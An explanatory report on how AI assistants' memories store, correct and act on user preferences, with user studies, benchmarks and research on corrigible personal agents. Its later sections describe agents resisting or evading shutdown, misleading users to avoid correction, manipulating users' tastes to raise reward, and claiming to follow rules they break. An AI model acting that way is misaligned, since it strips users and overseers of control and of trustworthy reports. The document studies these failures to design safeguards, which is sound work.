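The three companies' help pages, including OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, describe the following controls. Some controls depend on the user's plan or region.

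| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | A summary, saved memories, and sources under some answers | A list of topics that users can open and read | Saved entries, and a label on answers that used them |
| Edit | The summary or a saved memory | Any topic | Any saved entry |
| Delete | Single items, chats, files or the whole memory | Single topics, chats or the whole memory | Saved entries and chats |
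| May stay out of view | Details that the summary or sources omit | Facts in old chats that search can still find | Information that Gemini leaves out when asked what it knows |

Users of all three can also state a correction in a chat. Memory is on by default for Claude's individual plans and, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, for Gemini. People may have something to correct even if they never set up a memory.

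ChatGPT's summary can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources that it doesn't show individually. Ruth could read the whole summary, find nothing about her diet, and still get vegetarian meal plans. Choosing "Don't mention this again" wouldn't remove the fact, because that option makes ChatGPT mention it less often but doesn't delete the source.

Anthropic says that Claude's memory list shows everything Claude remembers and that edits to it apply to every later conversation. But on paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, and users turn this search on or off with a separate switch.

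Users can easily edit Gemini's saved entries, but Google holds other data about them too. Google's privacy notice from May 2026 lists "chat summaries and personalized insights" among the data it collects. To remove something that Gemini learned from a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. If Gemini had learned about Ruth's diet from her email, she would have to disconnect Gmail, and she would also lose Gemini's help with her flight bookings.

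### Why an edit may fail

If Ruth deletes the note that says she is vegetarian, the fact can remain stored elsewhere. OpenAI advises people who delete a saved memory to also delete the chat where they first shared the information, then check the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. Deleting only the chat can leave the saved memory in place. The same is true of Claude's current memory, but in the previous version, deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary.

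The assistant can also infer the fact again. A process that reads Ruth's chat history will find dozens of requests for meat-free recipes and perhaps one statement that she has changed her diet. If it treats that statement as just another piece of evidence, the recipes may outweigh it, as the horror trailers outweighed her denial in the earlier example. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page explains how dreaming weighs a correction against older conversations. OpenAI does warn that if someone turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in their history.

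New evidence can mislead the assistant too. Venkatachary gives the example of someone who buys heavy metal tickets for their brother and then gets suggestions for heavy metal concerts from Gemini. If Ruth orders a vegetarian meal for a guest, her assistant might conclude that she has given up meat again.

Even if the assistant has stored the correction, it may not retrieve it. Ruth might ask for "something nice for Saturday", which doesn't mention food or meat. The search could return several old dinner plans and miss the note about her new diet. Google lists overlooked corrections as a known fault of Gemini, especially when a prompt is ambiguous. In its example, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse.

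The model can also read a correction and fail to apply it. In an interview for *MemoSync*, a study of memory in coding agents (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one developer described asking an agent why it had ignored a stored rule. The agent apologised, promised to fix the problem and made the same mistake again. An assistant's apology or promise is therefore poor evidence that a correction has worked.

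A correction has to get past all four obstacles. If it had an independent 90% chance at each, it would work about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Replacing the note with "has eaten meat since October 2026" would probably work better than deleting it, because deletion leaves the old recipes as the only evidence of what Ruth eats. The dated statement indicates that those recipes are out of date.

### Tests of changed preferences

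ChatGPT has improved substantially in OpenAI's own tests. Its score for following preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, but that is still more than a quarter short of a perfect score. Its score for factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%.

The preference test includes cases such as whether ChatGPT suggests vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. ChatGPT therefore scores well by keeping a preference, but Ruth needs it to drop one. A separate score for accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. OpenAI's example of this kind of change is a trip that ends, which ChatGPT can work out from the date, but the date wouldn't show that Ruth had stopped being a vegetarian.

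Several research benchmarks come closer to Ruth's case. PersonaMem tests assistants on long histories in which the relevant evidence is sparse and mixed with other topics. According to *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), PersonaMem's questions cover how and why a preference changed over time, and whether the model can apply what it has learned to a new situation. An assistant could answer the first kind of question correctly by stating that Ruth used to be vegetarian, and still leave meat out of her meal plan.

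*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a test of how the assistant handles such a change. The evaluator sees an older preference, a newer one, the user's current question and the assistant's answer, and judges whether the answer follows the newer preference. Both preferences are in the assistant's memory, so the test focuses on choosing between them and would not detect an assistant that had never stored Ruth's correction.

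*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) separates the stages more fully, with a benchmark that tests whether an assistant learns a preference, selects the right one for the situation and acts on it. It covers interaction preferences, meaning how a person wants the assistant to deal with them. These can vary with context and time, and some change during the simulated history. Across four memory systems and four language models, systems that searched for relevant memories rarely supplied the applicable preference when the assistant had to decide. Keeping memories in files improved selection, but the assistants then applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong.

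That second error matters because a preference can be current and still irrelevant. When Ruth was vegetarian, she might have wanted a steak recipe for her nephew's birthday. *PairPref* (2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations covering 45 preferences. In one part of the test, the model sees the same four replies in both situations and has to change its choice when the preference doesn't apply. A system that always followed the latest stored preference would do well on MemSyco-Bench's test of updates but badly on PairPref.

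Researchers could test whether Ruth's correction would last by giving an assistant two years of vegetarian recipes and one correction, letting its background process run for several weeks, and then asking for a dinner plan without mentioning diet. They could locate any failure by inspecting the stored memory, the retrieved text and the answer separately.

### How people manage assistant memory

Many people don't know what an assistant stores. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the training data that shapes the model for everyone. Someone who believed the former would see no reason to correct a memory, and someone who believed the latter might think they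 couldn't.

One participant had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. The participant also complained that ChatGPT showed a notice when it updated a memory but not when it used one. ChatGPT now lists sources under some answers, which partly addresses this, although OpenAI says the list may not include everything that shaped a response.

Participants also saw a significant privacy threat in facts that the assistant had inferred without being told. Zhang, Ma and colleagues call managing these inferences "perhaps the most complex challenge". Participants wanted to see and delete what the assistant had inferred, and one also wanted to know how confident the assistant was. If Ruth's assistant inferred a health problem from her recipes, she would have no original statement to find and withdraw.

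People who do want to remove something often don't find the right control. In *What should AI forget?*, a 2026 study by Xu, Ding and colleagues, 15 people used a prototype assistant and imagined that they didn't want it to keep something they had told it. Only three found the memory page without help. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. All 15 had previously wanted an assistant not to keep something, so they were probably more motivated than most users.

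Zhang, Li and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, 11 of whom rarely inspected individual entries that their coding agents had saved. One developer opened the list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. Ten usually checked the memory only when something went wrong. Developers read technical files for a living, so ordinary users seem unlikely to review a long list regularly.

### Approving memories before the assistant saves them

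One alternative is to ask for approval before saving a memory. All 12 developers said they wanted this, and the researchers built a system, MemoSync, that works this way. It proposes new memories, flags old ones that seem outdated or contradictory, and saves only the changes that the developer approves. Each memory applies to one session, one project or everything the developer does. Before the agent starts work, the developer can see and change which memories it will use. Afterwards, a separate check reports whether the agent followed each one, because an agent may say it followed a rule that it broke.

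The researchers compared MemoSync with two common arrangements in an experiment with 132 people, 44 in each group. One group had automatic memory, which they could change only by asking the agent. In another, the participant and the agent could both edit a shared text file. Each participant built two web applications over four sessions. After each session, they rated how closely every stored memory matched what they wanted the agent to store.

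The average match in content was 88.0% with MemoSync, a statistically significant lead over both automatic memory (77.6%) and the text file (66.2%). When the measure also required the right scope, MemoSync scored 69.0% and the text file 50.0%, but MemoSync's lead over automatic memory was no longer significant. People using MemoSync also did better on the programming tasks and reported no greater workload, even though they checked and changed the memory much more often.

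The text file scored low even though anyone in that group could edit it directly. Being able to edit a memory evidently helps little if people don't notice what needs editing. An exploratory analysis supports this explanation, since people's more accurate knowledge of what the agent had stored accounted for most of MemoSync's advantage.

The measure somewhat favours approval. People are likely to say they want a memory they have just approved, and the ratings covered only what the agent had stored. If someone rejected a useful memory by mistake, its absence would not lower the score. The sessions were also short, with a median of 131 minutes for the whole study. The researchers separately gave MemoSync to nine developers for a week and found it fitted into their work, but a week is too short to show whether people would still read each proposal after a year.

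### Excluding information in advance

Another option is to tell the assistant what kinds of information it should never save. To find out what people would exclude, Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an assistant to forget something. They sorted the information into 15 categories, which included some familiar from privacy law, such as health and finances, as well as negative views of oneself and emotional disclosures.

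Sensitivity often depended on details within a category. Someone might be happy for the assistant to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for another job. Claude excludes health, religion, politics and several other sensitive subjects by default, and users can choose to include them. A job search doesn't clearly belong to any of the subjects Anthropic names.

The researchers built a prototype called FENCE that applies such rules automatically. A language model checks each message against the categories the user has chosen to protect. If it finds a match, the assistant can use the information in that conversation but saves nothing from the conversation to memory. This helps people who don't expect to say anything sensitive, because they would have to choose a temporary chat in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before they start.

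The same 15 people tried FENCE and the ordinary controls. Twelve found FENCE's handling of memory easier to understand, and ten trusted it more. Mental effort did not differ significantly between the two. FENCE's setup also explained how its memory worked, which may account for part of the gain in understanding.

Automatic exclusion depends on accurate classification. On a benchmark of 1,300 messages, the small model that FENCE used found 82% of the sensitive categories human reviewers had marked, and 68% of the labels it applied were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a larger model, found 94%, with 66% of its labels correct. Missed categories let unwanted information into memory, and incorrect labels exclude information the person may have wanted to keep.

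Even a correct label can lead to the wrong result. One participant pointed out that a novelist may want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. FENCE also excludes whole conversations, so one sensitive remark could stop it from saving anything from a months-long chat.

### When people prefer an answer without memory

An accurate memory does not always improve an answer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied memories and questions from their own use of ChatGPT. Language models answered each question once with relevant memories and once without, and participants chose the answer they preferred. The researchers varied how strongly they told the models to use the memories.

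| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

If the 821 judgments were spread evenly across the three instructions, chance could easily explain the small gaps in the first two rows, but probably not the gap in the last row. The researchers also selected questions for which memory made a substantial difference, so the results don't show how often memory helps in everyday use.

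Participants' choices were not very stable either. When ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Still, automatic evaluators chose the answers with memory much more often than the participants did. A company that relied on such evaluators could make its assistant use memories more than people want.

So even if the assistant has recorded Ruth's diet correctly, she may not want it to mention meat when she asks for a salad. Gemini lets users regenerate an answer without personalisation, which fixes that answer without deleting a memory that might be useful later.

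### Choosing when to involve the user

Approval, later editing and exclusion suit different errors.

| Option | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve before saving | Wrong inferences and memories with the wrong scope | Needs frequent attention and doesn't catch later changes |
| Edit later | Facts that were true but have changed | Depends on people noticing the error and finding every copy |
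| Exclude in advance | Information a person never wants the assistant to keep | Can lose useful context and misclassify messages |

Asking Ruth to approve what the assistant remembered would not have prevented her problem, because she would have been right to approve "is vegetarian" in 2024. Excluding her diet from its memory would have prevented it, but she would have had to repeat that she was vegetarian every time she asked for a recipe. Only a later edit can correct a fact that has changed, and the studies of users suggest that many people won't make one without help.

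Approving every memory would also be tedious. If Ruth's assistant proposed three a day, she would make over a thousand decisions a year, most of them about trivial facts. She would probably start approving memories without reading them. It makes more sense for the assistant to ask only about inferences, sensitive facts and anything an agent might act on without checking, and to save the rest without asking.

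Users would be more likely to make later edits if the assistant noticed conflicts and asked about them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose that when new information contradicts a memory, the system should point this out and ask the user what to do. After Ruth's second request for a chicken recipe, the assistant could ask whether she still wanted vegetarian meal plans. She wouldn't have to find a settings page or remember what she said in 2024. If she said no, the assistant could update the note, the summary and the old instruction together, and mark the recipe chats as outdated so that it didn't infer the same preference again.

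## Keeping personal agents correctable

Suppose Ruth's assistant can now order her groceries, answer invitations and book restaurants for her, based on what it has stored and inferred about her. When a recommender is wrong about Ruth, she can scroll past the video it suggests. But an agent that still lists her as a vegetarian may pay for a non-refundable table at a vegetarian restaurant for her nephew's birthday before she notices the error. She also can't take back a message it has sent in her name, and that message affects someone who never chose to use the agent.

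Ruth also has fewer chances to notice a mistake. A feed full of horror is hard to miss, but an agent that compares forty restaurants and books one shows her only the booking. She may never learn that an outdated preference ruled out the other thirty-nine.

An agent is correctable if it acts on its user's corrections to its aims and does not resist, evade or undo them. For Ruth, this means the agent has to let her object before it does something costly, and her objection has to change what it does next time.

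### When an agent should ask first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the decision to ask as a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose Ruth's agent is considering the vegetarian restaurant. It estimates a 0.6 probability that she would be pleased, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that the booking would spoil the birthday, which is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. The other two options are worth, on average:

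Book now: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Ask first: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is better because Ruth's answer depends on whether she would like the restaurant. A random power cut would stop the agent without giving it any information about what she would like.

People also make mistakes. If Ruth answers wrongly a fifth of the time, perhaps because she approves requests without reading them, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2. That is still better than booking without asking or doing nothing, but the advantage disappears as the agent becomes more confident.

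| Agent's estimate that Ruth would be pleased | Book now | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

An agent that is certain of its model gains nothing by asking, even if Ruth never errs, because it expects her to approve. If she sometimes errs, it expects to lose by asking, because it believes her answer could only stop a good booking. With these payoffs and a user who errs a fifth of the time, the agent expects to do better by booking without asking whenever its confidence exceeds 8/9, or about 0.89. In the earlier example, five horror videos raised a system's belief to 0.94, above this threshold, after Ruth had denied liking horror.

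The agent's confidence may also be misplaced. If only 60% of such bookings would please Ruth, an agent that puts the figure at 90% expects to gain 7 points per booking but loses 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people make mistakes, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want.

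Designers can't solve the problem by making agents as unsure as possible about what users want. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, too much uncertainty made the robot less valuable to the person, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. A grocery agent chooses among thousands of products, so its loss could be large. Some users also shouldn't have the final say. For example, the paper says that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

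The game leaves out the annoyance of answering questions. If each question annoys Ruth enough to lose her 1 point, and she never makes mistakes, asking about the restaurant is worthwhile only if there is more than a 5% chance that she would dislike it, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. For a yoghurt that would lose her only 2 points if it were wrong, the chance would have to be above 50%. An agent should therefore ask more readily when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

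In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. A real agent could read Ruth's email instead of asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### Obedience when the model is incomplete

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on that estimate. If people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, the second robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. Eventually, it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

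This result assumes that the robot's model can represent what the person cares about. Suppose Ruth's agent compares three butchers by price and delivery time:

| Butcher | Price | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| A | £20 | 1 day |
| B | £30 | 2 days |
| C | £40 | 3 days |

Ruth tells her agent to order sausages from B because the other butchers use an ingredient her nephew is allergic to. If the agent scores each butcher by a weighted sum of price and delivery time, B's score is always the average of the other two, so B can never score higher than both. The comedy about a haunted bakery could not reach the top of Ruth's feed for the same reason. An agent that relied only on its model would treat her instruction as a mistake and buy from A.

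In simulations, robots that lacked some relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and they sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than the fully obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way to detect missing features. Some set of preferences will usually explain a single order, so with one common method of estimation, a robot that has seen only one order should nearly always agree with it. Ruth's agent could obey her first ten orders and check whether its model could explain each one separately. If it often couldn't, the agent would keep obeying her. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. The paper recommends that robots eventually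 decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

### Why uncertainty may not be enough

An agent can be uncertain about what Ruth wants and still use the wrong rule for finding out. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it would have a reason to investigate. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off, because their objection would not change its aim.

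A shopping agent could have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a company builds it to minimise returned orders. The agent doesn't know which products Ruth will return, so it asks her and learns from her answers. Ruth explains that she often keeps things she doesn't want because returning them is a nuisance. The agent would use this information only if it helped to predict returns. It might even learn to prefer shops that make returns difficult.

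Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate the people in charge, and repairs or reports broken safety measures. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it even as it changes itself or creates other agents. They wrote about programmers correcting an agent, but a personal agent has both a developer and a user, who may disagree about what needs correcting.

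Rewarding the agent for stopping doesn't easily solve the problem. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a task and 2 for stopping when Ruth presses a button, and there is an even chance that she will press it. Its expected reward is 6. If it could prevent the press by misleading her, and doing so reduced its reward by 1, it would get 9. If the reward for stopping were 15, the agent would expect 12.5 by waiting, but it would get 14 by provoking her into pressing the button, if that also reduced its reward by 1. Setting the reward for stopping to 10 removes both incentives in this simple case, but it gives the agent no incentive to keep the button working.

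The off-switch game gives the robot a reason to allow shutdown by assuming that it already aims at what the human wants and treats the human's decision as evidence about it. The objection concerns cases where that assumption is false, so the two results are compatible, but it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's uncertainty alone. A developer could enforce Ruth's spending limits and stop commands in separate software, so they hold even if the agent misjudges her preferences. This works only as long as the agent can't disable that software or talk Ruth into changing the limits. Soares and colleagues expected corrigibility to become a problem once agents were capable enough to consider such options.

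### What robots learn from a push

People can correct a robot while it is acting, which makes robots a useful test of how an agent should interpret an objection. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues consider a robot arm that carries a coffee mug too high above a table, so a person pushes the arm down. Conventional robots yield to the push but return to their planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. The researchers' robot instead treats the push as evidence that its objective is wrong.

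The robot scores a path by a weighted sum of features, such as height above the table. After a push, it works out what path the person seems to want and updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns. If the planned path had an average height of 40 cm, the pushed path 25 cm, and α were 0.02, the weight on height would change by 0.02 × (25 − 40) = −0.3. Lower paths would then score higher, and it would keep the mug low for the rest of the task.

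Ten people tried both kinds of robot on three tasks, which were keeping a cup upright, close to the table and away from a laptop. They pushed the learning robot for less time and with less force, and it came closer to the desired path. They rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the conventional robot. However, they did not find it significantly more predictable, so a correction can work without the person understanding what it changed. One participant said that after a hard push the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

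The researchers had shown participants which path to aim for, and the robot's model included the feature that needed correcting. They also left open when a robot should apply a correction to later tasks. This matters for Ruth's agent because "not this restaurant" could apply to one evening or to every future booking.

### How an agent misreads a correction

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) examines corrections that the robot's model can't represent. For example, a robot arm carrying a cup comes too close to a person's body, so she pushes it away, which also lowers it slightly. If the robot tracks its distance from the table but not from people, it infers that she wants the cup closer to the table. Uncertainty about the weight of each feature doesn't prevent this error, because the robot only compares its existing explanations and doesn't check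 whether they are all wrong.

Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot noticed. The robot estimates

β = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − least effort needed for the same change))

where *k* is the number of directions in which the person can push, and effort is the square of the force. A high β suggests that the person meant to change that feature. In a simplified case with two directions, suppose someone pushes sideways with a force of 3 and down with a force of 1. The effort is 3² + 1² = 10, but a straight downward push would have lowered the arm as much with an effort of 1. This gives β = 2 / (2 × 9) = 0.11, so the robot should learn little about height. If the sideways force were only 0.2, β would be 25, and the robot should learn from the push.

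In a study with 12 people, this method significantly reduced errors when the correction concerned something missing from the robot's model, but made no significant difference when the model already included it. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes to parts of the task that had been right. But detecting that the robot's model can't explain a correction doesn't reveal what the person meant. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a later paper on the same approach, says that the method does not let the robot learn the behaviour the user wants.

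Ruth's agent could make the same kind of mistake. If it describes restaurants only by cuisine and price, and she cancels a steakhouse because it is too noisy for her nephew, it may conclude that she has again stopped eating meat. Cancelling is even less informative than a push, because it looks the same whatever the reason.

One remedy is to let the person teach the robot the feature it is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) describes a method in which the person guides the robot's arm from places where the missing feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach the robot to avoid a laptop, for example, the person could start with the arm above the laptop and move it away.

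Correcting an agent in words can be quicker. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to interpret requests such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The system can add the laptop as a feature, broaden it to all electronics, and drop features that no longer matter. In a simulated test that called for broadening a feature, a method that could only add new ones scored 0.59 on a scale from 0 (worst possible behaviour) to 1 (best). But an agent could also broaden a request too far, turning Ruth's "no steakhouses this week" into "no meat", so it should tell her how it has generalised what she said.

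The robot can also start the conversation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot stated which features it was unsure about and asked for demonstrations of them. It learned people's preferences significantly better than a robot that asked at random. After the cancelled booking, Ruth's agent could ask whether the problem was the food, the price or something else. It needs the "something else" option because a list of reasons drawn only from its model would leave out the noise.

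### Changing the user instead of the model

A company might measure its agent's success by how rarely users correct it. Corrections become rarer when the agent learns what people want, but also when people give up on correcting it or come to want what it already offers. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study this last possibility in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define user tampering as a recommender changing a person's preferences or opinions as part of a strategy to increase later engagement.

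The concern applies to systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Suppose Ruth's agent gets one point for each meal suggestion she accepts. She would accept 60% of its suggestions if it offered varied meals. If it kept suggesting one brand of ready meal, she would accept only 40% of the first 20 suggestions, but 90% of the rest because she had got used to it. Over 100 suggestions, the varied meals would earn 60 points, and the ready meals 20 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.9 = 80. An agent that considered only the next suggestion would offer varied meals, but one that maximised the total would push the ready meals and change Ruth's tastes, even if nobody had programmed it to manipulate her.

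Kasirzadeh and Evans represent this as a chain of causes, in which a recommendation affects the person's hidden interests, which affect later clicks and therefore the reward. In their simulation, a political content recommender using a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views then succeeded more often. The simulation was small, and the researchers had programmed the simulated users' opinions to shift in response to what they saw. The result shows that an ordinary algorithm will exploit such an effect if it exists. It does not establish how strong the effect is in real people or whether any platform's system exploits it.

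One reply is that designers can change the objective. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe other researchers' proposals to revise the reward or limit a system's ability to identify opportunities for manipulation, but argue that the remedies they examined are insufficient. Another reply is that influence is often harmless or welcome, and an agent that could never affect a user's tastes could hardly recommend anything new. For example, Ruth's nephew might win her over to horror films, and a good recommender might introduce her to a cuisine she had never tried.

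*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains why it is hard to separate good influence from bad. In its model, a person's preferences can change over time and in response to the AI, so the person may judge the same event differently before and after the change. If developers judged Ruth's agent by the preferences she had as a vegetarian, the agent would have a reason to discourage her from eating meat. If they judged it by the preferences she ended up with, it would have a reason to give her preferences that are easy to satisfy. The paper compares eight definitions of what the AI should aim for and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical.

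Some safeguards would still be useful. A developer could avoid rewarding an agent for receiving few corrections, and could survey users about their preferences outside the agent, before and after several months of use. Comparing their answers with those of similar people randomly given a different version would help show whether the agent was changing its users' preferences. Someone would still have to judge which changes people would endorse.

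### Experiments with agents that receive corrections

Recent experiments have mostly tested the simpler problem of whether an agent follows a correction it received earlier. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 19 coding tasks from one person's history with coding agents. Each task involved something the person had already corrected, such as leaving temporary files behind. The study removed the preference from each task and tested six models with different ways of supplying it.

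| How the agent received past corrections | Applicable preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 31.6% |
| Search through a memory system | 42.5% |
| Relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with an explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

Agents often broke a rule after retrieving it or even repeating it in their plan. Selecting the relevant rules made little difference, so having too much to read was not the agents' only difficulty.

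TellOnce turns a correction into a rule that states where it applies and any exceptions. When possible, it also creates a check that can block an action or require a revision. In a second experiment, simulated users corrected agents during one set of tasks, and the researchers then tested the agents on new tasks without further corrections. On a benchmark of general agent work, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference in 93.0% of rounds with an ordinary memory system and in 39.2% with TellOnce. On travel planning, the rates were 47.5% and 12.6%. Task success was broadly similar with both systems.

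The checks contributed much of the improvement on the first benchmark. When Sol received the same selected rules as text, without checks, it violated a preference in 55.5% of rounds. On travel planning, the text alone brought the rate down to 14.1%, so the checks added little. Even the full system violates preferences too often for an agent that spends money without asking.

*Leto* (2026) also found that agents often fail to follow a preference even when they have access to it. On a test in which the user states a preference and then talks about other things, an agent given the full conversation followed the preference in only 3.3% of cases. *Leto* puts preferences in a short standing profile, which contained the relevant preference in 84% of cases. The agent followed it in 64% of those.

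The benchmark in *Why Bother Me Again?* comes closest to the daily use of a personal agent. Four simulated users each worked with an agent over 99 sessions, set across four months. They had preferences about things like when the agent should ask for confirmation, some of which differed between work and personal life. Five times per user, something the agent did led the user to change a preference. The best memory system chose the right setting both before and after the change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for agents without memory. When the researchers told the agents the current preference directly, the figure was 98.3%.

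In one case, a user objected to an unprompted reminder. All the memory systems stored the objection, but three failed to retrieve it, and one of those retrieved the reminder instead. The agent then chose to keep sending reminders. Preferences about the agent's actions were also harder to get right than preferences about the style of its replies. Results from chat may therefore overstate how well agents that make purchases and bookings will follow corrections.

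These experiments used simulated users or recorded conversations, except the MemoSync experiment, which involved real people but only in short programming sessions. None tested whether an agent would respect corrections over months of handling someone's money and messages.

### Requirements that researchers can test

This work and the evidence from recommenders suggest five requirements for a correctable personal agent. The table shows which have support from experiments with agents.

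| Requirement | Status for personal agents |
|---|---|
| A readable preference model | Partly shown, with people using coding agents |
| Precedence for corrections over inferences | Inferred from recommenders |
| A stated scope and duration | Need for scope shown with simulated users; duration inferred from recommenders |
| A report of what each correction changed | Inferred from recommenders |
| Checks on later behaviour | Shown with simulated users |

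Ruth has to be able to read the agent's model of her, but the MemoSync experiment suggests that access alone may not help much. Researchers could plant a few errors in an agent's model of its user and measure how many users find them before the agent acts on them.

Instagram's recommender already gives users' edits precedence over its own inferences about them. To test whether an agent does the same, one could tell it that Ruth eats meat, have her order twenty vegetarian meals for a visiting friend, and see whether the agent goes back to assuming she is vegetarian. An agent should defer to Ruth about what she wants, but not about everything she says. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes that an agent treat a user's factual claims as hypotheses to check, so Ruth could overrule the agent about her diet but not about a restaurant's opening hours. An agent also shouldn't carry out every order.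 In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark on refusals, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it, and one of the better responses is to offer to fetch a dolly.

*Why Bother Me Again?* shows most clearly why a correction needs a stated scope. When a preference differed between work and personal life, the agent with the best memory system applied one context's preference to the other in 26.9% of cases. A test could give the agent a correction for work and check whether it also applies the correction to personal tasks. The evidence on how long corrections last comes from feeds, including the relapses on TikTok. If Ruth says "no restaurants over £40 until January", researchers could check whether the agent keeps to the limit when booking in December and has dropped it by February.

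A report would show Ruth how the agent had interpreted her correction, which stored facts it had changed and which pending orders it had cancelled. People found the robot helpful but no more predictable, which suggests why such a report might matter, though that study didn't test one. Researchers could give reports to a random half of an agent's users, have the agent misread some corrections, and compare how soon each group noticed the errors.

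The report can't replace a check on what the agent does, since an agent can describe a rule correctly and then break it. The check should run before any payment or message that Ruth couldn't undo, and it should use the order itself, not the agent's description of it. Researchers could test whether the check works outside simulations by recording real users' corrections and looking for violations weeks later, when nobody has reminded the agent. They should also count the good orders that the check blocks, because Ruth would probably turn it off if it stopped every second grocery order.
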